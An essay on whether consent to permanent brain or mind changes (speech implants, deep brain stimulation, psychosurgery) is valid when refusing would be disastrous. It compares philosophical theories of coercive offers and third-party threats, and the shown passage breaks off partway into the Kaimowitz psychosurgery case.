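# Consent to irreversible changes to the mind when the alternatives are severe

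## What valid consent requires and why severe alternatives put it in doubt

Valid consent is agreement that makes it permissible to do something to a person that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a surgeon who cuts into a patient without such agreement assaults her. Doubts about consent grow when a procedure permanently changes a person's brain or mind, and when the person has a severe alternative, meaning that refusing would leave them facing something very bad by ordinary standards, such as death, prison, paralysis or a depression that no drug relieves. Philosophers, doctors and courts have argued for more than fifty years about whether agreement under those conditions is valid consent.

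Casey Harrell faced severe alternatives when he decided whether to get an experimental brain implant that turns attempted speech into words. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the body. By July 2023, when he was 45, he could no longer speak to his four-year-old daughter, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, enrolled him in a trial of the implant. In Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell says that without a voice he would lose his livelihood and his contact with society, and that he was "desperate to avoid that". He calls the decision "both very easy and very prolonged", because he took his time checking whether the team would look after him during and after the surgery.

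Nothing in that account suggests that his consent was invalid. Yet he agreed because refusing was terrible, and in other situations people treat that as a reason to disregard an agreement. Steel and Wendler (2022), in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, discuss two such cases. In one, a patient agrees to surgery because her cancer will kill her without it. In the other, a victim hands over a wallet because a robber is holding a gun to the victim's head. Both choose sensibly to avoid death, but the surgeon may operate, while the robber may not keep the wallet. If lacking an acceptable alternative were enough to void consent, no dying patient could ever authorise surgery. Something other than the badness of the alternative must therefore explain why the robbery victim's consent is invalid.

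A mistake about whether consent is valid is more serious when the change is permanent. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, imagines a coercer who forces a victim to give $500 to a bystander. If she asks for the money back after she escapes, the bystander ought to return it, because her coerced agreement didn't make it his. That remedy isn't available when a patient's consent to the removal of brain tissue turns out to be invalid, because the tissue can't be returned.

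### Capacity, understanding and voluntariness

The standard American account of consent comes from *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979 and the Department of Health and Human Services still publishes. It divides consent to research into information, comprehension and voluntariness. *Ethical Challenges of Risk, Informed Consent, and Posttrial Responsibilities in Human Research* (Hendriks, Grady and colleagues, 2019), a review of studies with brain devices, divides it into disclosure, capacity and voluntariness. Disclosure is the researcher's job and is meant to help the person understand. Together, the two lists therefore leave three conditions for the person's own decision: capacity, understanding and voluntariness.

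Capacity is the ability to make the decision at hand. Doctors presume that adults have it. When they are unsure, they assess whether the patient can understand the proposal, appreciate what it means for them, reason about it and choose. Each assessment covers one decision, so the same person may have the capacity to consent to a blood test but not to brain surgery. Someone whose illness has taken away the ability to reason about the proposal cannot give valid consent, but a patient who merely cannot speak may still have capacity. Hendriks and colleagues point out that someone who is awake but almost completely paralysed may be perfectly able to decide and need help only in expressing the decision.

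Understanding means that the person grasps what they are agreeing to, including the risks and the alternatives. A signature does not prove this. The Belmont Report makes investigators responsible for checking understanding, holds that this duty grows as the risks become more serious, and suggests oral or written tests. Consent fails this condition if it rests on therapeutic misconception, a research participant's mistaken belief that the procedures in a trial are chosen for their personal benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in *Informed Consent* (2023) that even calling a study a "therapeutic trial" can encourage this mistake.

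Severely ill people can also fail to recognise some of their options. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials*, a review of interviews with patients in the earliest human trials of cancer drugs, found them generally well informed. In one of the underlying studies, however, which the review rates as low in quality, very few patients recognised palliative care or no treatment as an option. If the finding is right, those patients felt they had no choice because they did not understand their options, and a frank conversation might have corrected this.

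Voluntariness, the most disputed condition of valid consent, distinguishes the cancer patient from the robber's victim. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* describes the usual view in bioethics, that people act voluntarily when they will the action and no other person or condition controls them. Control can come from someone's threats or manipulation, or from a loss of self-control of the kind that mental illness can cause. Other theorists hold that voluntariness requires acceptable alternatives. Steel and Wendler reject both accounts because the cancer patient may feel little control and has no acceptable alternative, yet still gives valid consent.

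Steel and Wendler instead adopt the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's account, on which A coerces B when A threatens to deprive B of something B has a moral or legal right to unless B does something for A. The robber coerces his victim because he threatens her safety, which she has a right to. The surgeon does not threaten the patient, since nobody has a right to survive cancer without surgery. Steel and Wendler test the account on two dinners. A charity worker who runs free, government-funded meals tells an eligible visitor to bring a bottle of wine or go hungry. A private host tells an acquaintance to bring a bottle or stay away. Both guests must bring wine or miss dinner, but only the charity worker coerces, because only the visitor already had a right to the meal.

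This account is persuasive, but it shifts much of the difficulty to the question of who has a right to what. Suppose the charity has demanded wine from everybody for years. The demand leaves the visitor no worse off than they would be anyway, but a meal worse off than they would be if the charity gave what it owes. Philosophers call the point of comparison a baseline, which is moralised if it is what ought to happen and non-moralised if it is what would happen. The choice of baseline matters most for coercive offers, which are proposals that add an option but, according to some philosophers, still force the recipient's choice. Philosophers disagree about whether any such offers exist.

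Hendriks and colleagues record continuing disagreement about whether a lack of treatment options affects voluntariness at all. *Providing free heroin* argues that social conditions can pressure people into a trial without impairing their self-control. Some patients in the cancer-drug interviews knew that they could decline but still felt that they had no choice. One of them called the trial "the only choice I've got really". That remark is probably accurate. But the woman with operable cancer could say the same thing, and anyone who takes it as proof of invalid consent must also treat her consent as invalid.

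### Coercion, undue inducement and exploitation

The Belmont Report defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally makes to another to get compliance. HHS's later *Informed Consent FAQs* also include implicit threats, and give the example of an investigator who tells a patient that she will lose needed health services unless she joins the study. Undue influence typically works through an excessive or improper reward. The Belmont Report classifies the threat to withdraw health services as undue influence, although it meets the report's own definition of coercion. The FAQs classify it better, because the patient gives in to avoid a loss rather than to gain a reward.

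Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it distorts the recipient's judgement of the risks. HHS asks the boards that review research to watch for payments high enough to have this effect, and notes that the same sum will sway some people more than others. The FDA does not regard a genuine offer of payment as coercion, but a threat to withhold promised money would be. For someone in Harrell's position, hope is a likelier inducement than money. According to the FDA, researchers who overstate the possible benefit may unduly influence people who would otherwise have refused. Still, a patient who accepts a large risk because the disease is worse may be judging the risk well. Showing that the patient's judgement is distorted requires separate evidence, such as the patient being unable to say what might go wrong.

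Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's situation, and it can happen even when the person consents and benefits. *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants* describes exploitation in research as an unfair division of the gains between two sides, often because poverty, ignorance or extreme urgency has put one side in a weak position. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* distinguishes using people's poverty to get them to do what they otherwise would not from using it to get them to accept less than a fair price. A company might offer a paralysed man the only implant that could restore his speech, on condition that he pays for all repairs himself. If he understands the terms and is far better off with the implant, his consent may well be valid, but the company may still be exploiting him. A surgeon normally has to stop if someone has coerced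 the patient, but stopping because the terms are unfair would leave this man mute, so it is better to make the company improve the terms.

### Where the severe alternative comes from

On Wertheimer's account, the validity of consent depends heavily on who, if anyone, made the alternatives so severe. *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* concludes from this that desperate circumstances cannot wrongfully coerce anybody, because only agents have duties to breach. A natural misfortune such as ALS or cancer therefore does not invalidate consent, though it gives other people an opportunity to exploit the person suffering it.

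Consent is more doubtful when the person making the offer also controls what happens on refusal, as a robber does. Courts are a harder case. Hyatt and Lobmaier (2020), in *Medication assisted treatment (MAT) in criminal justice settings as a double-edged sword*, describe drug courts that offer defendants a monthly injection of naltrexone, a medicine that blocks the effects of opioids. Non-compliance can bring legal penalties, and defendants who have had the injection cannot stop the treatment at once, as they could with a daily dose. Hyatt and Lobmaier do not think such programmes are inherently coercive, but they want consent procedures as strict as those in medical research. That seems right where one institution controls both the treatment and the penalty.

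The threat may also come from a third party. Millum describes Mr R, who is blind and severely depressed and has not responded to medication. His psychiatrist recommends electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to induce a seizure. Mr R is terrified of it, but his family will stop caring for him at home unless he has it. In Millum's view, a threat voids consent only if it is both controlling and illegitimate. A robber who threatens only to mock people does not control their decisions. A woman who tells her boyfriend to pay rent or leave may control his decision, but she is within her rights. When a threat is both controlling and illegitimate, the coercer in effect makes a decision that belongs to the victim, so the consent is void even if someone other than the coercer receives it. The validity of Mr R's consent therefore depends on whether his family has the right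 to stop caring for him.

Others disagree. Stephen Mallary and colleagues, from whose work Millum adapted the case, compared a husband's coercion of his wife to appendicitis, a fact about her life for which the doctor bears no responsibility. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, report general agreement that consent is invalid when the coercer is also the one who receives it. When the coercer is a third party, they argue that consent can be partially valid but not fully valid. Millum allows that a doctor may sometimes proceed on invalid consent. If a thug will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo, and the tattooist has no other way to protect her, the tattooist does no wrong by tattooing her at her request. The general test is whether going ahead is a reasonable joint decision, given their other options.

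The combined choices of many people can make it hard to refuse even when no one issues a threat. HHS mentions students who feel pressure to join a study because everyone else in the class has joined. Social pressure can also shape a person's values. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an example in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. A patient accepts surgery that might cure or kill them because an unjust society has taught them that only productive lives have value. Pettigrew thinks this consent is less than fully effective because the society withheld ideas that might have led the patient to think otherwise. He contrasts this patient with Holt, who is pressured by society and a partner into having a child and comes to value parenthood by paying close attention to it. In his view, Holt's consent to a second child is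 fully effective because the pressure left Holt free to make up their own mind about what parenthood is like.

Pettigrew's argument concerns preferences that injustice has shaped, so it does not apply to a student who has no wish to join the study and only dislikes being the odd one out. The group has made refusing harder without changing the student's values, and on Wertheimer's account no one has coerced the student either. The pressure to consent can also have both natural and social causes. Harrell's disease is natural, but employers and governments help determine how much a man loses when he loses his voice.

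### Two kinds of brain implant, and the line between treatment and enhancement

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends electrical pulses into a chosen region of the brain. A surgeon places electrodes there and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin, and clinicians then adjust the stimulation to suit the patient. According to Hendriks and colleagues, by 2019 the FDA had approved DBS for Parkinson's disease, essential tremor and some epilepsy, and had allowed it on humanitarian grounds for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, while researchers were still testing it for depression. *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act* reports little consensus on exactly how DBS works.

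A brain-computer interface (BCI) of Harrell's kind works in the other direction, recording brain activity and turning it into commands or speech. Electrodes pick up signals in the part of the cortex that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to say a word, machine-learning software called a decoder translates the signals into text on a screen, which the computer can read aloud. UC Davis Health (2026) describes a newer version that also lets him use a personal computer by moving a cursor. Others are building similar devices, including Neuralink, which announced in November 2026 that the FDA had approved a late-stage trial that may take people with ALS (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

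Treatment addresses an illness or disability, whereas enhancement is meant to raise a healthy person's abilities. Harrell's implant is treatment because it restores something his disease took, even though it does not slow the disease. The same device can serve either purpose, depending on whether the user is ill, disabled or healthy. Researchers study weak electrical stimulation through the scalp as a therapy, for example, and companies already sell it to consumers who want better attention. The distinction affects how much risk researchers may ask people to take, because a healthy volunteer would face dangers such as stroke with no disease to treat. Hendriks and colleagues observe that acceptable risk is generally higher when participants might benefit medically. They add that when there is no such prospect, researchers record from inside the skull only in patients who already need brain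 surgery.

### Three ways a change can be irreversible

A change to the brain or mind is irreversible if it cannot be undone physically, cannot be undone psychologically, or can be undone only with serious loss to the person. The most familiar sense is the physical one, as in lesioning operations, where the surgeon destroys a small area of brain tissue that does not grow back. Doctors often prefer deep brain stimulation (DBS) because they can switch it off and remove the hardware. *Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD* reports one patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose surgeons took the device out and later put another in. The case shows that the hardware can be removed, but not that the brain returns to its earlier state. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, sets out the criticism that some effects may not depend on the stimulation and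 that long-term data are missing. Implanting the electrodes can also cause a haemorrhage or a stroke, and removing the device will not repair the damage.

A change in values or personality may last even where the tissue looks intact. Hendriks and colleagues list effects of DBS on mood, behaviour, personality and the sense of identity, which in rare cases were long-term and possibly irreversible. Some patients welcome such changes, others suffer from them, and families may disagree with patients about them. *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* argues that the problem may be greater in Parkinson's disease than in psychiatry. Psychiatric patients seek a mental change, while Parkinson's patients who want better control of their movements may undergo one they didn't ask for, because mental effects may be an integral part of the treatment. A change in values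 also affects any later decision to reverse it, because the patient would make that decision with the new values.

Dependence on an implant can make it irreversible in practice, even when the tissue and the personality are unharmed. UC Davis reports that Harrell uses his implant at home to talk, work and be with his family. A surgeon could remove it, but he would be silent again. Participants in this position need post-trial care, which means maintenance, replacement, removal and medical support for the implant after the study ends. Hendriks and colleagues found that trial budgets often leave out the cost of replacing the battery or removing the implant, and that health insurers refuse to pay for experimental implants.

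US rules require researchers to tell participants that they may leave a study at any time without penalty. In most research, this protects people who misjudged what they were agreeing to, because they can stop. But leaving a study does not reverse a lesion, and a man who speaks through his implant can leave only by giving up his ability to speak.

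## Can an offer be coercive? The slave owner, the millionaire and the gunman

Leaving a study does not undo brain surgery, so a surgeon needs to know before operating whether the patient's consent is valid. Coercion can make it invalid, and everyone agrees that threats can coerce. Offers are harder to judge because they add an option that people may turn down, and it seems odd that having more options could make someone less free. Yet some offers appear to leave people no more choice than a robber does. Robert Nozick, Alan Wertheimer, David Zimmerman and Joel Feinberg each proposed a theory to explain such cases.

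All four theories must allow that a dying patient can consent. Pugh (2018), in *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer*, uses this case against William Green, who argued in 1986 that a convict cannot choose freely between prison and castration because losing his liberty is such a great deprivation. The patient's alternative is at least as bad, so Green needs to identify a relevant difference between the two cases. One possible difference is that other people put the convict in prison, whereas nobody gave the patient the disease. The theories differ on why that matters and how much.

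### Nozick's slave owner

Nozick published his essay "Coercion" in 1969, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* it has influenced almost all later work by analytic philosophers. Slightly simplified, his view is that one person coerces another into doing something when six conditions hold:

1. The coercer aims to get the other person to do it.
2. The coercer communicates a claim to that person.
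3. The claim is that if the person refuses, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes refusing less attractive than complying.
4. The person finds the claim credible.
5. The person complies.
6. Part of the person's reason for complying is to make that consequence less likely.

A highwayman who gets a purse by pointing a gun at its owner meets all six conditions. If she refuses, he has only attempted coercion. He also hasn't coerced her if she thinks the gun is fake and hands over the purse out of pity, an example Kiener gives in *Coercion*.

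The third condition needs refining, because ordinary sellers also attach an unwelcome consequence to refusal when they withhold goods from customers who won't pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". Nozick distinguishes them by comparing each proposal with a baseline. The robber has made a threat, because a victim who refuses will die, although she would have been safe had he never approached her. The company has made an offer, because a patient who refuses to buy the drug would have died anyway. Nozick thinks this difference affects whether people act voluntarily. A rational person is willing to receive even an unattractive offer, since she can decline it, but she is not willing to be threatened, so what she does under threat is not fully voluntary.

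The baseline is harder to choose in Nozick's best-known case. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if we compare it with what usually happens, but a threat if we compare it with what ought to happen, since the owner should not beat him at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a life without beatings, so on this rule the owner is threatening him.

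Under the rule, the baseline can also be non-moralised. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant task as well. Suppose the dealer morally ought to supply no drugs. The addict prefers the usual sale to no sale, so the usual sale is the baseline. The new demand therefore counts as a threat, even though the dealer is withholding nothing that the dealer ought to provide.

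Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the two baselines, what would normally happen and what ought to happen, diverge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if preferences always mattered, far too much would count as coercion. Workers would prefer wages for doing nothing, so an employer who threatened to fire idle staff would be coercing them. Nozick can answer that his rule only lets people choose between the two baselines, and neither includes wages for idleness.

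Zimmerman (1981) objects in *Coercive Wage Offers* that a theory with two baselines needs two explanations of why coercion is wrong, and this objection is harder to answer. The slave owner's breach of duty may explain why his coercion is wrong, but it cannot explain why coercion is wrong when the coercer only departs from what normally happens. Nozick later moved towards an account based on rights.

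### Wertheimer's test and the justly held prisoner

Wertheimer uses only the moralised baseline when the question is whether consent is valid. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, quote the test that he developed with Franklin Miller. Coercion invalidates consent only if two conditions hold:

- The person seeking consent proposes to violate the other person's rights, or to break an obligation to them, if they refuse.
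- The other person has no reasonable alternative to accepting.

Whether an alternative is reasonable depends on the demand. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable alternative to signing a contract, but it would not justify committing murder.

The first condition separates the surgeon from the robber. Millum and Garnett add that even a surgeon who charges a dying patient a fee does not coerce them, unless the patient has a right to free treatment. Wertheimer and Miller (2014), in *There are (STILL) no coercive offers*, use the same reasoning to argue that offering sex offenders release if they accept castration does not coerce them.

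Serena Olsaretti objects that this approach misdescribes voluntariness. The state does not violate a justly convicted prisoner's rights by locking him up, but he is not in prison voluntarily. What happens to someone can therefore be involuntary even when their rights are respected. If valid consent has to be voluntary, asking only whether rights were violated may be the wrong test for it.

Zimmerman has a related worry, drawn from an old dispute about whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve. Socialists and free-market liberals both think this dispute is about freedom. If coercion depended on rights, they would first have to settle whether capitalism is just, and Zimmerman says nobody would then care whether it was also coercive.

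A defender of Wertheimer can accept what Olsaretti says about the prisoner. The state does not need the prisoner's consent to hold him, so his unwillingness doesn't make the imprisonment wrong. Wertheimer's test is for a different question, which is when one person may rely on another's agreement. Non-moralised theories have trouble with that question. On these theories, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, just as a robber coerces his victim. But Kiener reports that defenders of these theories often admit they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent. They may have to add a judgement about whether the demand was legitimate, or about how harmful the alternatives were.

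This reply succeeds, but it means that voluntariness, as a condition of valid consent, has to mean freedom from wrongful control by other people rather than being happy with the choice one faces. We already need something like this definition to explain why the sick patient's consent is valid even though she does not want to choose between surgery and death.

### Zimmerman's two factories

Zimmerman wants to explain what is wrong with the slave owner's proposal without first deciding who has which rights. He always takes the normal course of events as his baseline, so he agrees that the owner makes a genuine offer. The slave would rather choose between a task and a beating than simply be beaten. But he would much rather not be a slave, and in Zimmerman's view this makes the offer coercive.

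Almost everyone who receives an offer would prefer to start from some better position, so Zimmerman adds two restrictions. The better position must be feasible, which rules out anything historically, technologically or economically impossible. The person making the offer must also be actively preventing the recipient from being in that position.

He illustrates the second restriction with two factory owners on an island. In one version, an owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him a job much worse than those on the mainland. In the other, a rival owner finds the man before the kidnapper returns and offers him an equally bad job. In both versions the man will starve if he refuses. Both owners exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because the kidnapper is the one who has kept him from the mainland.

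An offer can be coercive even if the person making it did not cause the whole emergency. Suppose someone secretly removes the life jacket from a boat, knowing that the passenger cannot swim. If the boat then capsizes and he demands the passenger's life savings for an easy rescue, he coerces the passenger. Zimmerman is also inclined to say that a trader who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an infected customer an outrageous price coerces her. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's stock, charging the same price would be exploitation but not coercion.

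Intention may matter too. One prosecutor charges a man with heroin trafficking because the evidence is strong, and only later thinks of offering a lesser charge in return for information. Another has a weak case and brings the serious charge to frighten the man into a plea bargain. Zimmerman thinks that only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive.

The stakes also have to be high enough. Let A be doing what the coercer wants, T the threatened consequence, and u the value of an outcome to the victim. Zimmerman's condition for coercion by threat is roughly:

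u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

Here n is a threshold. "Your money or your life" passes it easily, but "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" does not. Zimmerman cannot decide about someone who demands $199 by threatening to throw ink on a $200 blazer.

That uncertainty is a problem for irreversible surgery. The more a patient dreads an operation, the smaller the gap between having it and suffering the threatened consequence. Under the formula, a demand for a dreaded operation therefore counts as less coercive than a demand for a minor one backed by the same threat. A better test would measure how bad both options are, as well as the difference between them.

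An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's paper used two cases to raise another difficulty. In the first, a thief takes a car that its owner needs to earn a living, and offers to return it if the owner does a disagreeable task. In the second, the person who needs the car had stolen it years earlier from a man with many cars, who takes it back and makes the same offer. Both offerers have taken away a car that the recipient badly wants, but only the first offer is clearly coercive. The difference seems to be who had a right to the car. Zimmerman answers that he is unsure about the second case, and that we may have to give up some intuitions if his theory best explains why coercion is wrong.

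This answer is hard to accept in medicine. A hospital that locks its implants in a storeroom actively prevents patients from taking them for free, partly so that patients or their insurers will pay, yet it does not coerce a patient who buys one at a fair price. The natural explanation is that the implants belong to the hospital, but this relies on the rights that Zimmerman wanted to leave out. He is still right that causing someone's desperation and then profiting from it is worse than only profiting from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, however, that the coercion in such cases may lie in what the offerer did beforehand, such as the kidnapping, rather than in the job offer.

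### Feinberg's millionaire

In Feinberg's best-known example, a woman's child will die without surgery she cannot afford. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for a time. On Zimmerman's theory, he does not coerce her, provided he caused neither the illness nor her poverty. Feinberg thinks the millionaire does coerce her. He compares the millionaire with a gunman who threatens to shoot the child unless the woman sleeps with him. From her standpoint, Feinberg writes, the millionaire's terms are "as irresistible as the gunman's would have been and every bit as repugnant".

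Feinberg calls an offer coercive in effect when it forces the recipient's choice by making the offerer's terms her only alternative to something intolerable. It is also coercive in intent if the offerer makes it in order to force her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that extremely tempting offers would then count as coercive, because they too put great pressure on people. But Pugh explains that Feinberg separates coercive offers from enticements by requiring that at least one of the alternatives be a great evil in itself, not just a smaller benefit. Under this requirement, a huge salary does not coerce someone who already has a decent job.

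Feinberg thinks that the woman who accepts the millionaire's offer validly consents, but that the gunman's victim does not. In his view, consent is virtually always invalid when the exploiter deliberately created the victim's vulnerability, but often remains valid when he merely found it. Valid consent does not excuse the millionaire, who may still wrong the woman in other ways. Feinberg thinks illness, too, can put pressure on a patient and make her choice less than fully voluntary without making her consent invalid.

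Pugh asks why the origin of the pressure should matter so much. If pressure makes a proposal coercive, and the millionaire and the gunman put the same pressure on the woman, her consent should be equally valid or invalid in both cases. Feinberg admitted that his conclusions on this point were murky. Pugh suggests that Feinberg's defenders might use Gerald Dworkin's idea that coercion subordinates one person's will to another's. A gunman who creates an emergency to use it controls the woman's decision more completely than a millionaire who comes across an existing one. That seems right, but it means that control, not the amount of pressure, explains why consent is invalid.

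Millum and Garnett distinguish two kinds of coercion, which makes the disagreement easier to settle. One kind invalidates consent, and for this they accept Wertheimer's test. They call the other "coercion as subjection". It occurs when three conditions hold:

- Someone acts because it is her only way to avoid something that she considers unacceptably bad.
- Another person has got her to act by helping to make this true.
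- That person has motives for getting her to act that she does not share.

The millionaire meets all three conditions. A donor who gives a poor woman money only to help her does not meet the third, because she wants to be helped too. Subjection is bad for people but may be worth accepting. For example, a starving man who takes degrading work for food has to serve someone else's purposes, but he is better off than if he had starved.

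The distinction helps explain why people who oversee research often disagree with philosophers. Millum and Garnett cite a survey of ethics board members, researchers and others involved in research on human subjects. In it, 65% of respondents called an offer of payment coercive if it leads people to join a study they would otherwise refuse, and 82% did so if payment made participants feel they had no reasonable alternative. Most philosophers who have written about the question say payment does not coerce. On Millum and Garnett's account, the respondents may have noticed a real harm, but not one that invalidates consent.

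Much of the dispute between Feinberg and Wertheimer is about the word "coercion". Feinberg says the millionaire coerces the woman, and Wertheimer's test implies he does not, but neither treats her consent as invalid.

### When someone else makes the threat

In all these cases, the person who exerts the pressure also receives the consent. Suppose instead that a gang will kill a man unless he gets a brain implant, and he asks a surgeon with no connection to the gang to put it in. His consent would plainly be invalid if the surgeon had made the threat herself, but it is less clear what she may do when someone else made it.

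On Millum's view, she is in the tattooist's position and may act on the man's invalid consent if operating is a reasonable joint decision. Millum illustrates such a decision with a woman whom someone will beat unless she sells her bicycle for $100. The buyer needs a bicycle for work and cannot afford to give $100 away. She would prefer a gift of the money to a sale, and either one to the beating. He would most like the sale, but would rather walk away than give her the money. If each takes the other's position as seriously as their own, they rule out the beating as too bad for her and the gift as too costly for him. That leaves the sale, so he may buy the bicycle.

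Millum reaches a different verdict about a woman whose pimp will beat her unless she earns $500 in an evening. She offers a client sex for $100. Miller and Wertheimer argued that her consent is valid because the client is not the one threatening her. Millum replies that a client with $100 to spend on sex can probably afford to give her the money. If he knows about the threat and still insists on sex, he is using the threat to get what he wants.

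The same reasoning applies to the surgeon. She must not implant the device if she can easily call the police or help the patient convince the gang that she has operated, and he would prefer that. If nothing else will save him and he asks her to go ahead, she may. Because the implant is permanent, she should look much harder for an alternative than someone buying a bicycle, who could later return it.

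The surgeon will often not know about the threat. Millum discusses a woman in rural Nigeria who tells researchers that her husband decides whether she may join a study. She may be describing how the couple make decisions together, or her husband may be threatening her. The researchers have a duty to find out more, but their questions could put her in danger if he learns that they suspect him.

Other philosophers think that consent can be valid despite a third party's threat. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, discusses a man who hires a bodyguard because a criminal has threatened him. It would be strange to say that the bodyguard has no right to his fee. Enoch explains this by arguing that people consent to one thing rather than another, and that the effect of their consent depends on what each side was already entitled to. The man agrees to pay rather than go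 without protection, and the bodyguard did not owe him free protection. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that such consent is valid if the person's options include everything that the recipient of the consent has a duty to offer, and no autonomy-reducing option that the recipient has a duty not to offer.

On any of these views, a surgeon who had offered all the help she owed could probably operate. The views differ over how to describe what happened to the patient. Millum's description has an advantage because, even if the surgeon does nothing wrong, the patient ends up with a permanent device in his brain against his will, and the gang has wronged him by forcing him to accept it.

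### One implant, four offerers

Suppose a chemical leak has damaged a woman's brain. She can no longer speak, but she understands everything and can still work by typing. An implant would let her speak through a computer, but removing it later would destroy more brain tissue. She knows this, and in each of four versions of the story she agrees to the implant.

In the first version, a doctor who had nothing to do with the leak offers the implant at an ordinary fee. In the second, the firm that caused the leak makes the offer. The firm owes her enough compensation to live decently without the implant, but it wants to test the device and will pay her nothing unless she accepts it. In the third, her employer threatens to dismiss her if she refuses, and she is unlikely to find other work. In the fourth, the only surgeon who can help demands everything she owns, although a modest fee would cover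 his costs.

Nozick and Zimmerman wrote about coercion rather than medical consent, so their verdicts here assume that coercion makes consent invalid.

| Who offers the implant | Nozick (1969) | Wertheimer | Zimmerman | Feinberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor at an ordinary fee | Valid: she is no worse off for the offer | Valid: the doctor breaks no duty if she refuses | Valid: the doctor is not keeping her from anything better | Valid, though her injury makes the choice less voluntary |
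| Firm that caused the injury and withholds compensation | Invalid: she ought to get the money anyway | Invalid: the firm will break a duty if she refuses | Invalid: the firm is keeping her from a better position | Probably invalid: the firm deliberately makes her more vulnerable |
| Employer threatening dismissal | Invalid, even if the employer has a right to dismiss her | Invalid only if dismissal would violate her rights | Invalid if losing the job is bad enough | Invalid if losing the job is a great evil to her |
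| Rescuer asking an excessive price | Valid, unless he ought to help for less | Valid, unless he has a duty to help for less | Valid: he exploits her but does not coerce her | Usually valid, though the offer is coercive |

All four theories allow the doctor to operate, as they must if sick patients are to be able to consent. They also agree about the firm, but mainly because it is withholding money that it owes. Suppose it paid the compensation in full and then offered her the implant with no conditions. Nozick and Wertheimer would not object to her consent. Zimmerman and Feinberg might hesitate, because the firm injured her. But Feinberg's rule concerns vulnerability that someone creates deliberately, and Zimmerman suspects that intention matters, so an accidental leak would probably not invalidate her consent on either view. The same question about intention would arise if an AI company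 sold implants to workers whom its own products had displaced.

The theories disagree most about the employer's case. The employee would normally keep her job, so for Nozick and Zimmerman the employer is threatening her, whatever its rights. On Wertheimer's test, whether this is a threat depends on whether the employer has the right to dismiss her for refusing. If only legal rights counted, "have brain surgery or lose your job" would leave her consent valid wherever employers can dismiss staff for any reason, which is hard to believe.

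Wertheimer's test also covers moral rights, and Kiener describes moralised theories that go further. On these views, a proposal can be illegitimate because it ties an otherwise legitimate act to an improper demand. Kiener's example is a person who threatens to report someone's crimes to the police unless they join a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but using that threat to recruit a research participant is not. An employer could likewise be entitled to dismiss staff for many reasons and still have no right to make a job depend on a permanent change to the brain. This is the best way to repair Wertheimer's test, because it makes the woman's consent to her employer invalid while still allowing the doctor to treat her.

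In the rescuer case, the woman's consent to the operation can be separated from her promise to pay. Zimmerman thinks a drowning man who promises his life savings to a chance rescuer is probably not bound by the promise, because the terms are so exploitative, even though the rescuer did not coerce him. The woman's promise could fail to bind her for the same reason, while her consent to the operation is still valid. A court could then reduce the fee without treating the operation as an assault.

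## Psychosurgery on a detained patient: Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health (1973)

The woman in the implant example could accept or refuse the stated terms of each offer, but people in a closed institution may also feel unstated pressure. *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973) concerns a man who agreed to experimental psychosurgery, brain surgery intended to change behaviour or emotions, after more than 17 years in a state hospital. He said nobody had pressed him to agree. Three judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court nevertheless held that a patient detained against his will by the state cannot validly consent to such an operation.

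### John Doe and the experiment on aggression

The court called the patient John Doe, although his real name, Louis Smith, became public during the case. He was about 18 and already a psychiatric patient when prosecutors charged him with murdering a student nurse and then raping her. In January 1955 a county court committed him to Ionia State Hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath" without a criminal trial. In 1968 Michigan repealed the law under which he had been committed, but it continued to detain him.

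In 1972 Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, doctors at the state-run Lafayette Clinic in Detroit, proposed an experiment on 24 men whom Michigan held as criminal sexual psychopaths. Some would have surgery on the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion, and the others would take a drug that counteracts male hormones. The doctors wanted to test whether either treatment could control aggression in institutions. They found only one suitable candidate, Doe, and decided to go ahead with him. Yet Slovenko, in *Psychosurgery*, reports that Doe had shown no violent outbursts in all his years of confinement, though he felt he had a problem with self-control.

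Doe signed a consent form in October 1972. Surgeons would first place fine wires in his brain to record its activity and to see whether weak currents set off rage or sexual urges. If they found a small abnormal area, they would destroy it with a current, and they might cut out a larger one. The form listed paralysis, difficulty with speech and thinking, and death among the risks. Doe's parents signed too, but testified later that they had agreed only to the placement of the wires.

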